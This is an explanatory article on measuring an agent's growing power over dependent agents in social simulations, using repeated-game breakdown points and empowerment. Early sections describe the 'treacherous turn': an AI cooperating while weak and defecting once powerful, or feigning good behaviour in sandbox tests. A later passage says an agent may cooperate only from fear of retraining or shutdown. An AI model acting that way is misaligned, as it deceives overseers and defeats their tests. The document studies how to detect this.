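# Measuring an agent's growing power over other agents in social simulations

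## Why an agent's power must be measured, and a worked example

A social simulation is a computer model in which several agents share one world and affect one another's results. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses what to do next. It may be a simple learning rule, a neural network, or a language model that plays a character. Researchers build these models to find out when agents cooperate and when they exploit each other, and some researchers now vary how much power each agent has. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) had four language-model agents share a common resource over twelve rounds, and varied the order of turns and the right to extract. Cooperation was fragile and did not carry over from equal settings to unequal ones.

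Suppose one agent in a social simulation grows steadily stronger while the others come to depend on it. If it helped them only because it benefited from helping, it should stop at some level of power, but if it cares about them, it should continue. To look for that level, we have to measure power, which is difficult because an agent can grow stronger in several ways, and not all of them change its reasons for cooperating.

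### States, actions, policies and rewards

The state of a simulated world is its full situation at one moment, including where everyone is, who owns what, and which buildings still stand. An action is a move an agent can make in that state. After each action, the agent receives a reward, a number measuring how well it did, which game theorists call a payoff. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

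In reinforcement learning, the agent tries out actions and a learning algorithm shifts its policy towards those that brought more reward. Later rewards count too, but usually for less than immediate ones. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes the standard setting as a path through a finite set of states, along which the agent tries to maximize the discounted sum of its rewards. The discount factor, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. The closer δ is to 1, the more an agent will give up now to keep a partner who will be useful in later rounds.

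Cooperation is a property of an agent's policy more than of any single move. Simple games on paper treat "cooperate" as a single choice, but in a simulated world an agent has to find its partner, travel there and do its share of the work. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) makes this point in favour of richer simulations over small payoff tables. However, the results of a simulation can also be reduced to such a table. In Wolfpack, a game from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), two learning wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a set radius receives a reward that grows with the number of wolves present. Some wolves learned to find each other first and then hunt together, while others learned to find the prey and wait for their partner. The researchers classed the policies learned where teamwork paid well as cooperative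 and those learned where it paid poorly as uncooperative, then estimated what each pairing earned. This produced a two-by-two payoff table which, depending on the settings, had the structure of the prisoner's dilemma or another classic dilemma. A small table can therefore summarize a large simulated world, as long as readers remember that each row and column represents a whole policy.

### Why good behaviour at low power proves little

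Instrumental cooperation means helping others only because it benefits the helper, now or later. While both are weak, an agent that cooperates instrumentally and an agent that cares about its partners can behave the same way, since both have reason to keep their partners well. If both kinds of agent are equally likely to produce the same record, even a thousand rounds of kindness don't change the odds that an agent is one kind rather than the other.

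The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-known statement of the worry in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagines researchers who test an AI system in a closed environment, see it become more cooperative as it grows more intelligent, and release it because of this. Once the system is strong enough, it stops cooperating and acts on its own values, without warning or provocation. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn". An Alignment Forum page, *Treacherous Turn*, explains the idea in terms of trade. An agent below a certain capability may seem to care about others' interests because trading with them benefits it, but beyond that capability it can get more by other means.

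Bostrom warns against reading his story too narrowly, since the system need not be biding its time. Its goal may be, for example, to make its sponsor happy. At first it pursues this goal by working well, but once it has more power, it can make the sponsor happier by putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain, a method nobody had in mind. This case is hard to handle for any test that sorts agents into the selfish and the caring, because the system never pretended and its goal never changed.

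Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asks whether designers could give a future AI something like human social drives, and he describes two candidates in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. "Sympathy Reward" is the reward a person gets from thinking that a friend feels good. "Approval Reward" is the special case where the friend is thinking about that person, and it leads people to want esteem and to take pride in their virtues. Byrnes worries that the decency that grows out of approval depends on some small chance of getting caught, and would collapse under an extreme imbalance of power.

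Byrnes argues both sides. He reports that when he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. A vastly more capable agent could find lies that it could not even imagine being caught in, and then nothing would hold it back. On the other hand, he dreads being caught in a lie even by people who would hardly mind, and he contradicts people in public without much distress when he is sure he is right. So the motive looks more like pride in honesty than fear of exposure. He concludes that some motives of this kind can survive extreme imbalances of power, but only under the right conditions. One of his examples is Lee Kuan Yew, who kept great power for thirty years and in Byrnes's view stayed fairly humble. The evidence on both sides is introspection and anecdote, which is a good reason to want an experiment.

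Byrnes also notes that such an experiment could mislead, because a ruthless agent that fears getting caught will wait until it has a very good plan. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* he doubts that tests in a closed environment, or sandbox, could show on their own that an AI with human-like drives is safe. An AI that keeps learning will settle into whatever behaviour suits it in the real world, much as grown children who move to a distant city often drop the habits their parents worked to teach them.

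A useful test must therefore take the agent past the breakdown point, where a purely self-interested agent would gain by ending cooperation. An experimenter who raises the wrong kind of power may wrongly believe that the agent has passed this point, and will then attribute its cooperation to kindness even though cooperating still benefits it.

### Power to, power over, and power left unused

Philosophers and social scientists have argued for decades about what power is, and two of their distinctions matter for measuring it. One is between power-to, the ability to do things, and power-over, a relation between two parties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) traces the idea of power as ability to Thomas Hobbes, who defined power as a person's present means to some future good. Under Tarsney's similar modern definition, an agent has more power if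 it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl wrote that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Some theorists treat power-over as a kind of power-to, the ability to impose one's will, while others hold that the two are fundamentally different.

In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) distinguishes three forms of power-over. A can make B's life go better or worse, change B's options, or influence B's beliefs and desires. Lazar calls the size and robustness of these effects the degree of power, and how much of B's life they reach its scope. An agent that decides whether another survives has a much higher degree of power than one that decides only which notices the other reads, even if it makes that decision every day.

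These definitions mostly leave out what B can do in return. *A mathematical theory of power* (2024) quotes a condition from the economist Samuel Bowles that includes it. For A to have power over B, it is enough that A can move B's actions in A's favour by imposing or threatening sanctions, while B cannot do the same to A. If each can do this to the other, neither meets the condition.

The other distinction is between having power and using it. The political theorist Steven Lukes came to define power as a potential that its holder may never use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives the standard example of a "benevolent" slaver who leaves the enslaved alone but still has power over them, because his power depends on what he is able to do, whether or not he is willing to do it.

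A test of an agent's motives has to measure the power the agent holds, because the experimenter is trying to find out whether the agent uses that power against others. A measure based on use would give a low score to a powerful agent that treats others well, and so would misclassify it as weak. In a simulation, unlike in history, an experimenter can stop the world at any state, restart it from there with a different action, and record what the agent could have done, including everything it chose not to do.

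### The worked example: K and D

Two agents, K and D, meet in repeated rounds. K is the stronger agent, and the experimenter will increase its power. D is the dependent agent, meaning that K's actions partly determine what happens to D.

In each round D may supply K with goods worth b = 4 to K, which lowers D's payoff by 1. In the same round K may care for D, which lowers K's payoff by c = 1 and raises D's by 3. (Caring *for* D is an act that K can perform from any motive, including caring *about* D.) If D does not supply K, K receives only its stand-alone payoff w, the value of what it can make for itself. At the start K can make nothing, so w = 0. Each cell shows what K and D receive in one round.

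| | D supplies goods | D does not supply |
|---|---|---|
| **K cares for D** | K 3, D 2 | K w − 1, D 3 |
| **K does not care for D** | K 4, D −1 | K w, D 0 |

When both cooperate, K receives goods worth 4 and gives up 1 to provide care, for a net gain of 3. D receives care worth 3 and gives up 1 to provide the goods, for a net gain of 2. K does best in a single round by taking the goods and giving nothing, which leaves D with a loss of 1.

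When w = 0, both agents face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains 1 in that round by withholding help, whatever the other does, but if both withhold, they get 0 and 0 instead of 3 and 2. When the game is repeated, a self-interested K has a reason to cooperate, because D can stop supplying. The strength of that reason depends on w and on how much K values later rounds.

Suppose K values each unit of D's payoff as a fraction α of a unit of its own. Caring for D lowers K's payoff by 1 and raises D's by 3, whether or not D supplies goods, so care is worthwhile to K even without those goods when 3α > 1, or α > 1/3. This condition doesn't depend on the stand-alone payoff w, so K will keep caring for D however high w rises. If α is positive but below 1/3, K still needs D's goods to make care worthwhile, but it should stop only at a somewhat higher w than an agent with no regard for D.

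In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) had 120 participants play two 50-round games each, much like the one here. The payoffs were ranked in the same order: 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a player who exploited a cooperator, who got −2. After each round, players could give up one unit to punish their partner. A weak player's punishment took one unit from the partner, and a strong player's took four. Strong players cooperated in 84% of rounds with strong partners and in 78% with weak ones. Weak partners were themselves less cooperative, and players tended to answer cooperation with cooperation, so the gap doesn't establish that power corrupted the strong players. The gap may have been small because strong players, though able to do more harm, could earn nothing in the main game unless their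 partner cooperated.

### Three ways for K to grow

The experimenter can now make K more powerful along any of three paths, each starting from the same table with w = 0.

On path A, K becomes able to reach 64 places instead of 4, so its power to do things grows. But the table and everything that passes between K and D stay the same.

Path B gives K a new action, destroying D's shelter, which is worth 7 to D. This raises the most D can lose in a round from 1 to 8. K can also gain from threatening the shelter without destroying it. If K demanded goods under this threat and offered no care, D would do better to supply them at a loss of 1 than to refuse at a loss of 7. Bone and colleagues call such an arrangement coercion, and distinguish it from punishment, because the victim would be better off if it could avoid the aggressor altogether. They let their players opt out of any round so that the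 strong could not trap the weak in this way, but D cannot opt out.

On path C, K learns to provide for itself, and w rises from 0 to 3.2. This gives K no new ability to affect D, but it reduces how much D can harm K. At the start, D could lower K's payoff by 4 by withholding the goods, and K could lower D's by 3 by withholding care, so Bowles's condition did not hold in either direction. At the end of the path, D's refusal lowers K's payoff by only 0.8, and K gets 3.2 a round on its own, compared with 3 from mutual cooperation.

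In a rich simulation, the three kinds of growth may well occur together, as when an agent that gains territory also gains weapons and farmland. A measure could then rise just as cooperation ends, even if what it measures played no part in ending it. When the three kinds of growth are kept separate, K can gain sixteen times as many places to go and still depend on D for all its food.

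## When cooperation for advantage stops paying

On path C, K learns to provide for itself, and at some value of w a self-interested K gains by betraying D. That value depends on how D responds to a betrayal and how much K values later rounds.

### Deriving the breakdown point

Suppose D supplies goods as long as K has always cared for it, and stops permanently the first time K doesn't. Game theorists call this policy Grim. K can then compare a future in which it keeps caring for D and the goods continue with one in which it stops and loses them.

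If K keeps caring, it receives b − c = 3 in every round. A payoff one round away counts for δ of its value, a payoff two rounds away for δ², and so on. Since 1 + δ + δ² + … adds up to 1/(1 − δ), the whole stream is worth (b − c)/(1 − δ). If K takes the goods and gives no care, it receives b = 4 in this round and w in every later one, which is worth b + δw/(1 − δ). Cooperation pays as long as

(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b + δw/(1 − δ).

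Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives b − c ≥ b − δb + δw, which simplifies to

δ(b − w) ≥ c.

D's leverage over K, written L, is b − w, the amount D's help adds to K's payoff per round. In the condition, K compares what it saves by betraying D, which is c in every round starting now, with what it loses, which is L in every round starting with the next. The loss starts one round later, so K multiplies it by δ.

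With δ = 0.9, leverage must be at least 1/0.9, or 1.11, so K does better by cooperating until w passes 2.89. At that point K still earns slightly more with D than alone (3 a round against 2.89), but the difference is too small to outweigh the 1 that K saves by cheating once, so cooperation ends before K becomes fully independent.

The breakdown point depends on K's patience, δ, as well as its power. With δ = 0.5, cooperation needs leverage of at least 2 and ends at w = 2. An experimenter who doesn't know K's δ can't tell whether K at w = 2.5 has already passed its breakdown point. But δ can also stand for the chance of another round, which an experimenter can set and announce. Dal Bó did this with human players in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, using a random rule to end each game. The prospect of future rounds significantly reduced opportunism, and the effect closely matched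 the theory's predictions.

Path A changes none of the four quantities in the condition, so δ(b − w) stays at 3.6, far above c = 1. Path B also leaves them unchanged as long as K does not use the shelter as a threat. On path C, leverage falls to 0.8, below c, so a self-interested K would not keep cooperating, however patient it is.

The same calculation shows how much higher w can rise before an agent with some regard for D should stop. With δ = 0.9, the limit is w = 3.12 if K values each unit of D's payoff at α = 0.1 of a unit of its own, and 3.36 if α = 0.2. Path C ends before w reaches 3.36, so an agent with α = 0.2 would pass the test, as would one that would care for D at any w. The experimenter would have to raise w past 3.36 to tell them apart. The limit rises towards 3.67 as α approaches 1/3, so above 3.67 only an agent that would care for D even without D's goods has reason to continue.

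### The same condition in any prisoner's dilemma

Textbooks label the four payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma with letters. T, the temptation, is what a player gets by defecting against a cooperator. R, the reward, comes from mutual cooperation, and P, the punishment, from mutual defection. S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who cooperates with a defector. Against a partner who never forgives, cooperation pays if

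δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For K, T is b, R is b − c and P is w, so the numerator is c and the denominator is L. This gives the condition already derived.

| K's stand-alone payoff w | D's leverage L | Lowest δ at which K cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 2.89 | 1.11 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1 | none below 1 |

Each player has its own T, R, P and S. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) define these payoffs separately for each learning agent in a simulated world, as the long-run value of a cooperative or an uncooperative policy. D's temptation is 3, its reward 2 and its punishment 0, so D needs a δ of at least 1/3. D is therefore slightly more tempted to cheat than K at the start, but K is more tempted once w passes 1.

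*Cooperation in Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Outside Options* (Fujiwara-Greve and Yasuda, 2009) analyses almost the same situation. One of the two players can leave after any round and receive a fixed payoff per round from then on. In the paper's example, a player gets 7 from mutual cooperation, 9 from exploiting a cooperator and 1 from mutual defection, so without an exit a δ of 0.25 is enough to sustain cooperation. When the first player can leave and receive 6 a round, the required δ rises to 2/3. As the outside payoff approaches the payoff from cooperation, the required δ approaches 1.

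In their model, fluctuation in w can also matter as much as its average. Suppose the outside payoff is 7.5 or 4.5 with equal chance each round, instead of always 6. At δ = 0.6, a fixed payoff of 6 rules out cooperation, but with the random payoff the first player does slightly better by cooperating until the 7.5 comes up and then leaving. A rise in w that K can foresee has the opposite effect and can end cooperation early, which the later section on gradual and sudden growth discusses.

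### What the folk theorem allows

D cannot keep K cooperating for longer by threatening something worse than Grim. The worst D can do to K is withhold the goods, and K's best response is to give no care, which leaves K with w. This is K's minmax payoff, the least that the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. Grim already threatens K with w in every later round, so no threat can be worse. By the same reasoning, Fujiwara-Greve and Yasuda conclude that when this threat fails to sustain constant cooperation, no other threat will succeed. K's growth on path C is thus a rise in its minmax payoff.

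Under the folk theorem, players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them at least the minmax payoff, provided δ is close enough to 1 (Hübner, Staab and colleagues, 2024, *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas*). "Sustain" means that no player would gain by changing its policy alone, which game theorists call an equilibrium.

The theorem also permits bad outcomes. Mutual refusal is an equilibrium at every δ, because neither K nor D gains by being the only one to help. A self-interested K may therefore refuse to cooperate long before w reaches 2.89. If K stops cooperating early, the experimenter learns little about K's motives.

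K and D could also agree on less care. Suppose K can provide any amount of care and, at w = 3.2, D accepts 60% of the usual amount. K then gives up 0.6 and D receives 1.8. K nets 3.4 a round, more than it could make alone, and D nets 0.8. Cheating would save K 0.6, which is less than the discounted leverage of 0.72. So even at the end of path C, a purely self-interested K might keep caring for D, but at a lower level. An experimenter who wants one clear breakdown point has to make D withdraw after any shortfall, and should in any case record how much care K gives.

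### Experiments with unequal partners

People in repeated games respond to these incentives approximately. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from many experiments and found that cooperation was more likely where it could be an equilibrium. In their earlier experiment, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it fell to low levels as players gained experience. Most of this work used equal players.

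In *Social dilemmas among unequals*, Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019) drop that assumption and argue that reciprocity works only if each player has enough leverage over the others. Their condition for full cooperation has the same form as K's. It requires that δ times what a player would lose if the others stopped contributing be at least what the player would save by not contributing.

The experimenters tested the theory online with 436 participants in pairs. In each round, both players received tokens and chose how many to put in a shared pot. The experimenters multiplied each contribution by that player's productivity and split the total equally. With a productivity of 1.6, each token contributed returns 0.8 to both players, so the giver loses 0.2. If both players start with 50 tokens and contribute them all, each loses 10 on their own contribution and gains 40 from their partner's.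 If one starts with 75 and the other with 25, and both again contribute everything, the player with 75 loses 15 and gains only 20.

The table shows the five treatments. The lowest δ comes from applying the condition to the more tempted player in each pair.

| Treatment | Tokens | Productivities | Lowest δ for full cooperation | Share of tokens contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.25 | 72.2% |
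| Unequal tokens | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.75 | 49.0% |
| Unequal productivities | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.37 | 72.8% |
| Richer player more productive | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.23 | 73.5% |
| Richer player less productive | 75 and 25 | 1.3 and 1.9 | none below 1 | 45.5% |

Each game lasted at least 20 rounds, and each round from then on had a 50% chance of being followed by another. That chance is high enough for full cooperation in the three treatments with high contributions, but too low in the other two. However, the first 20 rounds were guaranteed, so 50% can't simply be used as δ for the whole game.

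In the last treatment, full cooperation can't be an equilibrium at any δ, yet players still contributed almost half their tokens. Hauser and colleagues report that the richer players gave 39.7% of their tokens and the poorer ones 62.9%. In 12.4% of rounds both gave exactly 25 tokens, which was everything the poorer player had and a third of what the richer one had. Many of the richer players seem to have matched the number of tokens the poorer player gave, which let them give less without giving nothing. The experiment is good evidence that cooperation falls when leverage is too low, but weak evidence that it stops at the calculated point.

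Unequal tokens reduced contributions between equally productive players, but when the richer player was also the more productive, pairs with 75 and 25 tokens contributed as much as equal pairs. The richer player got back 0.95 for each token given, so that player lost only 3.75 by giving all 75 and gained 16.25 from the partner's contribution. Hübner and colleagues extend the theory to groups of any size and measure the resilience of cooperation by the lowest δ that can sustain it. In one of their three-player examples, the most productive player holds almost all the tokens, and a δ of 0.005 is enough. But Hauser and colleagues prove that, for any given δ, full cooperation becomes impossible once one player's share of the tokens is too large.

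The evidence is less clear on which side stops first. Disadvantaged players defected more often in several experiments that Demir and colleagues review, and the weak partners cooperated less in Bone and colleagues' experiment. But in another experiment in Demir and colleagues' review, players with high rewards cooperated less. If D might stop first, K's refusal could be mere retaliation, so it helps to program D's policy instead of letting D learn one.

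Payoffs can be unequal even when nobody has cheated. When K and D cooperate fully, for example, K gets 3 and D gets 2. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025) distinguishes equality, where both players receive the same, from fairness, where they share gains in the proportion that mutual cooperation would produce. The two differ only when the players are unequal. Demir and colleagues found that training methods which penalise raw differences in reward can push unequal agents towards defection.

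The experiment closest to path C is in *At-Will Relationships* (Wilson and Wu, 2016). Pairs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.8, in which either player could end the relationship and collect a fixed payoff in each remaining round. When both players had the same exit payoff, its size had little effect on cooperation. The theory predicts a limit rather than a steady decline, so this result doesn't contradict it, but it doesn't support the limit either. The division of the exit payoffs mattered much more. When the player who left got the larger share, the vast majority left at the first opportunity, even though on average they would have earned more by staying and defecting on each other. However, these players had to leave first to get the larger share, whereas K has the better exit whatever D does.

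### When D's withdrawal is uncertain

The limit of 2.89 holds only if D will withdraw after a betrayal and never come back, and K knows this. If D supplies goods whatever happens, K loses nothing by betraying D, and a self-interested K gives no care even at w = 0. The test therefore cannot start from self-interested cooperation if D is obedient, such as a program with a fixed instruction to help. A threat against D's shelter on path B has the same effect if K carries it out whenever D refuses.

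D also has a reason to forgive. If it withdraws permanently, it loses the 2 a round that renewed cooperation would bring, so K may expect it to relent. If agents sometimes make mistakes, D may even need to forgive. In the simulations that Hauser and colleagues ran with occasional errors, Grim could not sustain cooperation, and Win-Stay Lose-Shift did better. This policy contributes when all players made the same relative contribution in the previous round and otherwise gives nothing, so both players lose one round of cooperation after a single betrayal. Against such a D, K compares the 1 it saves now with the loss of cooperation in the next round, and cooperates only if δ(b − c − w) ≥ c. At δ = 0.9, the limit on w falls from 2.89 under permanent withdrawal to 1.89.

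K acts on its beliefs about D, which may be wrong. Suppose K thinks that D will notice a betrayal and withdraw for good with probability q, and will otherwise carry on as before. K's expected loss is then proportional to q. With δ = 0.9, the limit is 2.78 if q is 0.5 and 1.89 if q is 0.1. K will also stop cooperating too early if it overestimates its stand-alone payoff, and too late if it underestimates it. An agent that has failed to learn how D responds can produce a record that looks like breakdown, as the section comparing the measures explains.

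### Other partners and onlookers

So far D has been K's only partner. If K can replace D, its alternative to D is another partner rather than life alone. Suppose K can betray D and immediately find a newcomer who offers the same terms. K would then get 3 a round after the betrayal, so D's leverage would be 1, which is too little to deter betrayal at any δ below 1. This is true even if K can make nothing for itself and would starve without partners, because K needs the dependents as a group but doesn't need any particular one.

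A free choice of partners can also protect cooperation. *Repeated games with partner choice* notes that a player can leave to escape punishment, but can also leave a partner who does not cooperate. Partners can also make leaving less attractive. Fujiwara-Greve and Yasuda describe earlier models in which full cooperation from the first round can be exploited by players who defect and run, so partners start small and build up trust. K then loses something by starting again with a stranger, and D regains some leverage.

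Newcomers can do more if they know how K treated its last partner. Let ρ be what K gains per round, net of any costs, from dealing with others who would shun it if it betrayed D. Betrayal now costs K both D's help and this income, so cooperation pays if

δ(b − w + ρ) ≥ c.

At the end of path C, with δ = 0.9 and D's leverage at 0.8, a ρ of 0.31 is enough for K to care for D. If w rises to 4, D's goods add nothing to what K can make for itself, but K will still care for D if ρ is at least 1.11. A good reputation then fully substitutes for D's leverage. An observer who looked only at K and D might well take K's care for kindness, because K has no use for D.

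The substitute depends on what others find out. If others have only a 50% chance of hearing of the betrayal, ρ counts for half, and K needs 0.62 at the end of path C instead of 0.31. In his survey *Cooperation in Large Societies*, Wolitzky (2022) stresses that the scope for cooperation depends on who meets whom, what they know, and which rewards and punishments they can use. Simulations differ widely in these respects, and a betrayer loses much less where nobody can look up the betrayal. *Learning partner selection rules that sustain cooperation in social dilemmas (2024)* describes a game in which either player can break off and receive a random new partner, and contrasts it with models in which everyone can observe the whole population's past decisions.

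An experimenter can remove the dependents who are watching, or count their help as part of the leverage over K, but removing the experimenter is harder. If K believes that whoever runs the simulation will punish a betrayal by retraining it or shutting it down, that expected loss enters the condition just as ρ does, and K may keep caring for D no matter how large w becomes.

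## Counting options and measuring empowerment

On path A, the number of places K can reach rises from 4 to 64. Both numbers are option counts, which measure how many distinct states or outcomes an agent can bring about within a set time. Option counts are convenient in simulations because an experimenter can compute them without knowing the agents' goals. Empowerment refines the count to account for chance, the limits of K's senses and other agents. Both measures change a lot on path A but hardly at all on path C, where a self-interested K eventually gains by betraying D.

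### Counting reachable states

To count K's options, an experimenter sets a horizon of n steps, restarts the simulation many times from the same state, and counts the different states K ends up in after n steps. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, call this number "discrete choice". They count the states an agent has some chance of reaching under its own policy, and their agents act randomly enough to vary their moves. If K always does the same thing, the experimenter has to try the other actions for K, or the count may be 1.

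The total also depends on how finely the experimenter divides the world into states. If a state records only where K is, K has 64 options at the end of path A. If it also records whether K is carrying a lamp, which K can pick up or put down anywhere, the count is 128. Neither count is more correct, so two counts are comparable only if they use the same description of the world. Recording things K cannot influence can also raise the count. If states record whether it is raining, for example, K can end up in twice as many of them.

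A plain count gives a place K almost never visits the same weight as one it visits daily. Entropy corrects this by measuring, in bits, how uncertain an observer is about an outcome before seeing it. The entropy of an uncertain outcome S is H(S) = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible result. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and 64 equally likely places have 6 bits, since 2⁶ = 64. If K instead ends up at the farm in 90% of runs and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining 63 places, the count is still 64, but the entropy is only 1.07 bits, barely more than for two equally likely places.

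Franzmeyer and colleagues call this version "entropic choice". The version that needs the least computation, "immediate choice", is the entropy of the agent's next action, assuming that different actions lead to different states.

### Training an agent to enlarge another's options

Franzmeyer and colleagues reasoned that one agent could help another without knowing its goals by giving it more options, since having more options is useful for most goals. They first trained an agent they call the leader, then froze its policy and trained a helper whose only reward was how much choice the leader had.

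In one grid world, the leader wants an apple behind a door that stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. In another, the door is always open and the apple lies in a dead end, so the helper only has to keep out of the way. With a long horizon and a high discount factor, the helper held the door open in the first world and kept its distance in the second. With a short horizon, it stood at the mouth of the dead end, blocking the leader from the apple, because the leader has fewer moves inside a dead end than outside and the apple doesn't add to the count.

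The other two experiments used immediate choice. In a foraging game, two agents must stand on different sides of an apple at the same time to collect it. With a cooperative partner, the leader earned 94.3% of the normalised reward and had 55.3% of the maximum possible choice, compared with 4.0% and 19.1% with a partner that moved at random. A helper trained only on the leader's choice helped the leader about as much as one trained directly on the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers trained on the leader's choice protected it from pursuers better than helpers trained on its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that the choice signal was easier to learn from because it arrived at every step, whereas the reward changed mainly when a pursuer caught the leader.

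So agents with more options tend to be more successful in worlds where agents usually fail by getting stuck, but not in the dead end, where the most valuable state also leaves the agent the fewest options.

This kind of helper could serve as a control in a test of K's motives. Its reward depends on D's options and not on anything D gives in return, so it should keep helping however high w rises. A test that classed it as self-interested would be faulty. The experimenter would first have to check that it does help, because the helper at the dead end obstructed the leader even though it had no selfish motive.

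### From option counts to empowerment

Rain raises the option count and the entropy of K's future but gives K no power. Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, excludes this effect because it counts only differences that K's actions make and that K can perceive. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) motivate the idea with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open.

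The definition rests on mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose K either pulls a lever or leaves it alone, with equal probability, and then sees a gate either open or shut. The mutual information between K's action A and the gate's state S is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A),

where H(S|A) is the uncertainty about the gate that remains once the observer knows what K did. If the gate always follows the lever, the observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty and has none left, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the gate opens at random, knowing K's action doesn't help and the mutual information is 0, even though the gate still has two possible states. If the gate follows the lever nine times out of ten, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits and the mutual information is 0.53.

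These figures depend on how often K takes each action. Suppose K has a third action, which leaves the gate to a coin toss. If K takes all three actions equally often, the mutual information is 0.67 bits. If it never tosses the coin and takes the other two equally often, it is 1 bit. Empowerment is the largest value that any mix of actions can produce:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S).

Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity, the most information that can pass reliably from a channel's input to its output. Here the input is K's action and the output is what K later observes. Since the formula uses the best possible mix of actions, regardless of K's habits, empowerment measures the power K holds whether or not K uses it, as a test of motives requires.

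For a horizon of n steps, A is a sequence of n actions and S is what K observes at the end. When outcomes involve chance, the standard Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the best mix of sequences. It starts with all sequences equally likely and repeatedly shifts probability towards those whose results differ most from the average result.

In a deterministic world, where each sequence of actions has exactly one result, no calculation of this kind is necessary. Once an observer knows A, no uncertainty about S remains, so H(S|A) = 0 and the mutual information is simply H(S). That is largest when K makes all N distinguishable results equally likely, which gives

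empowerment = log₂ N.

Path A thus raises K's empowerment from log₂ 4 = 2 bits to log₂ 64 = 6 bits. Each extra bit means twice as many distinguishable results. Salge and colleagues show the same relation in a maze of ten by ten squares, where an agent can move in four directions or stay put. Its five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the most confined squares, where it can reach 11 squares, to 5.52 bits in the most open, where it can reach 46.

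### Paths B and C in bits

On path C, where K learns to provide for itself, it can still reach only 4 places, so its empowerment stays at 2 bits if it observes only its location. If K also observes whether it has made anything, the number of distinguishable results can at most double, which adds at most 1 bit. K gains that bit as soon as w rises above 0, and its empowerment does not change when w passes 2.89, the breakdown point for δ = 0.9.

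Letting K observe quantities more finely would not solve this problem. If K could choose how much to make and observe the amount, K's empowerment would rise with the number of amounts K could tell apart, and it would rise just as much if the product were worthless to K.

Path B adds 1 bit if K observes whether D's shelter is standing. Painting a fence that K can see would also add 1 bit, although losing the shelter lowers D's payoff by 7 and painting the fence does not lower it.

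### The role of senses and knowledge

Salge and colleagues describe a variation with a box in the middle of an open grid. If the agent can both push and see the box, its empowerment is highest near the box, because two routes to the same square may leave the box in different positions. If it can push the box but not see it, empowerment is the same everywhere, as if there were no box. If the box is fixed, it blocks the agent's way and lowers empowerment nearby, whether or not the agent can see it.

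This can mislead an experimenter in a social simulation, because if K's sensors do not show what happens to D, K's effects on D add nothing to K's empowerment, however severe they are. The experimenter can avoid this problem by measuring how much information K's actions carry about the full state of the world instead of about K's observations, but then every detail of that state counts, including many that matter to no one.

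An agent's empowerment also depends on what it knows. Suppose that each day, with equal chance, pulling a lever either opens a gate or shuts it, and leaving the lever alone does the opposite. If K knows which kind of day it is, K has 1 bit of empowerment. If K doesn't know, then as far as it can tell, each action is equally likely to open or shut the gate, so it has none. K can therefore gain empowerment by learning, without any change in the world or in its abilities.

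Most published calculations also assume that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. Letting it react to what it sees along the way can raise its empowerment, as Capdepuy showed in an example that Salge and colleagues report. This could matter a great deal here, since K may influence D mostly through its responses to D's moves.

### Effective empowerment

In many simulations, finding the best mix of actions takes too much computation, so researchers skip that step and compute the mutual information for the actions the agent actually takes. The result, called effective empowerment, reflects what the agent usually does as well as what it can do.

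Mutual information is symmetric, so I(A; S) also equals H(A) − H(A|S) and cannot exceed H(A), the uncertainty about the agent's actions. If K always walks straight to the farm, H(A) is 0 and so is its effective empowerment, even if it could reach 63 other places. If K goes to the farm in 90% of runs and spreads the rest evenly over the other 63 places, its effective empowerment is 1.07 bits, against a capacity of 6. Capable agents are often predictable because a given goal may have only one best route.

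This could mislead a test of motives. If K had long been able to destroy D's shelter, K's power would appear to grow only when K first destroyed it, and the experimenter might conclude that growing power had caused the harm.

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) illustrate effective empowerment with two agents locked in separate rooms, where only one agent has a key. They write that the agent with the key has more effective empowerment even if it chooses not to leave. That is true of the maximum mutual information, but under a policy that never uses the key, the mutual information is the same for both agents. Their estimate partly avoids this problem because it ignores the agent's own policy. It tries each possible first action equally often, then moves all agents at random for the remaining steps.

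### One agent's empowerment depends on the others

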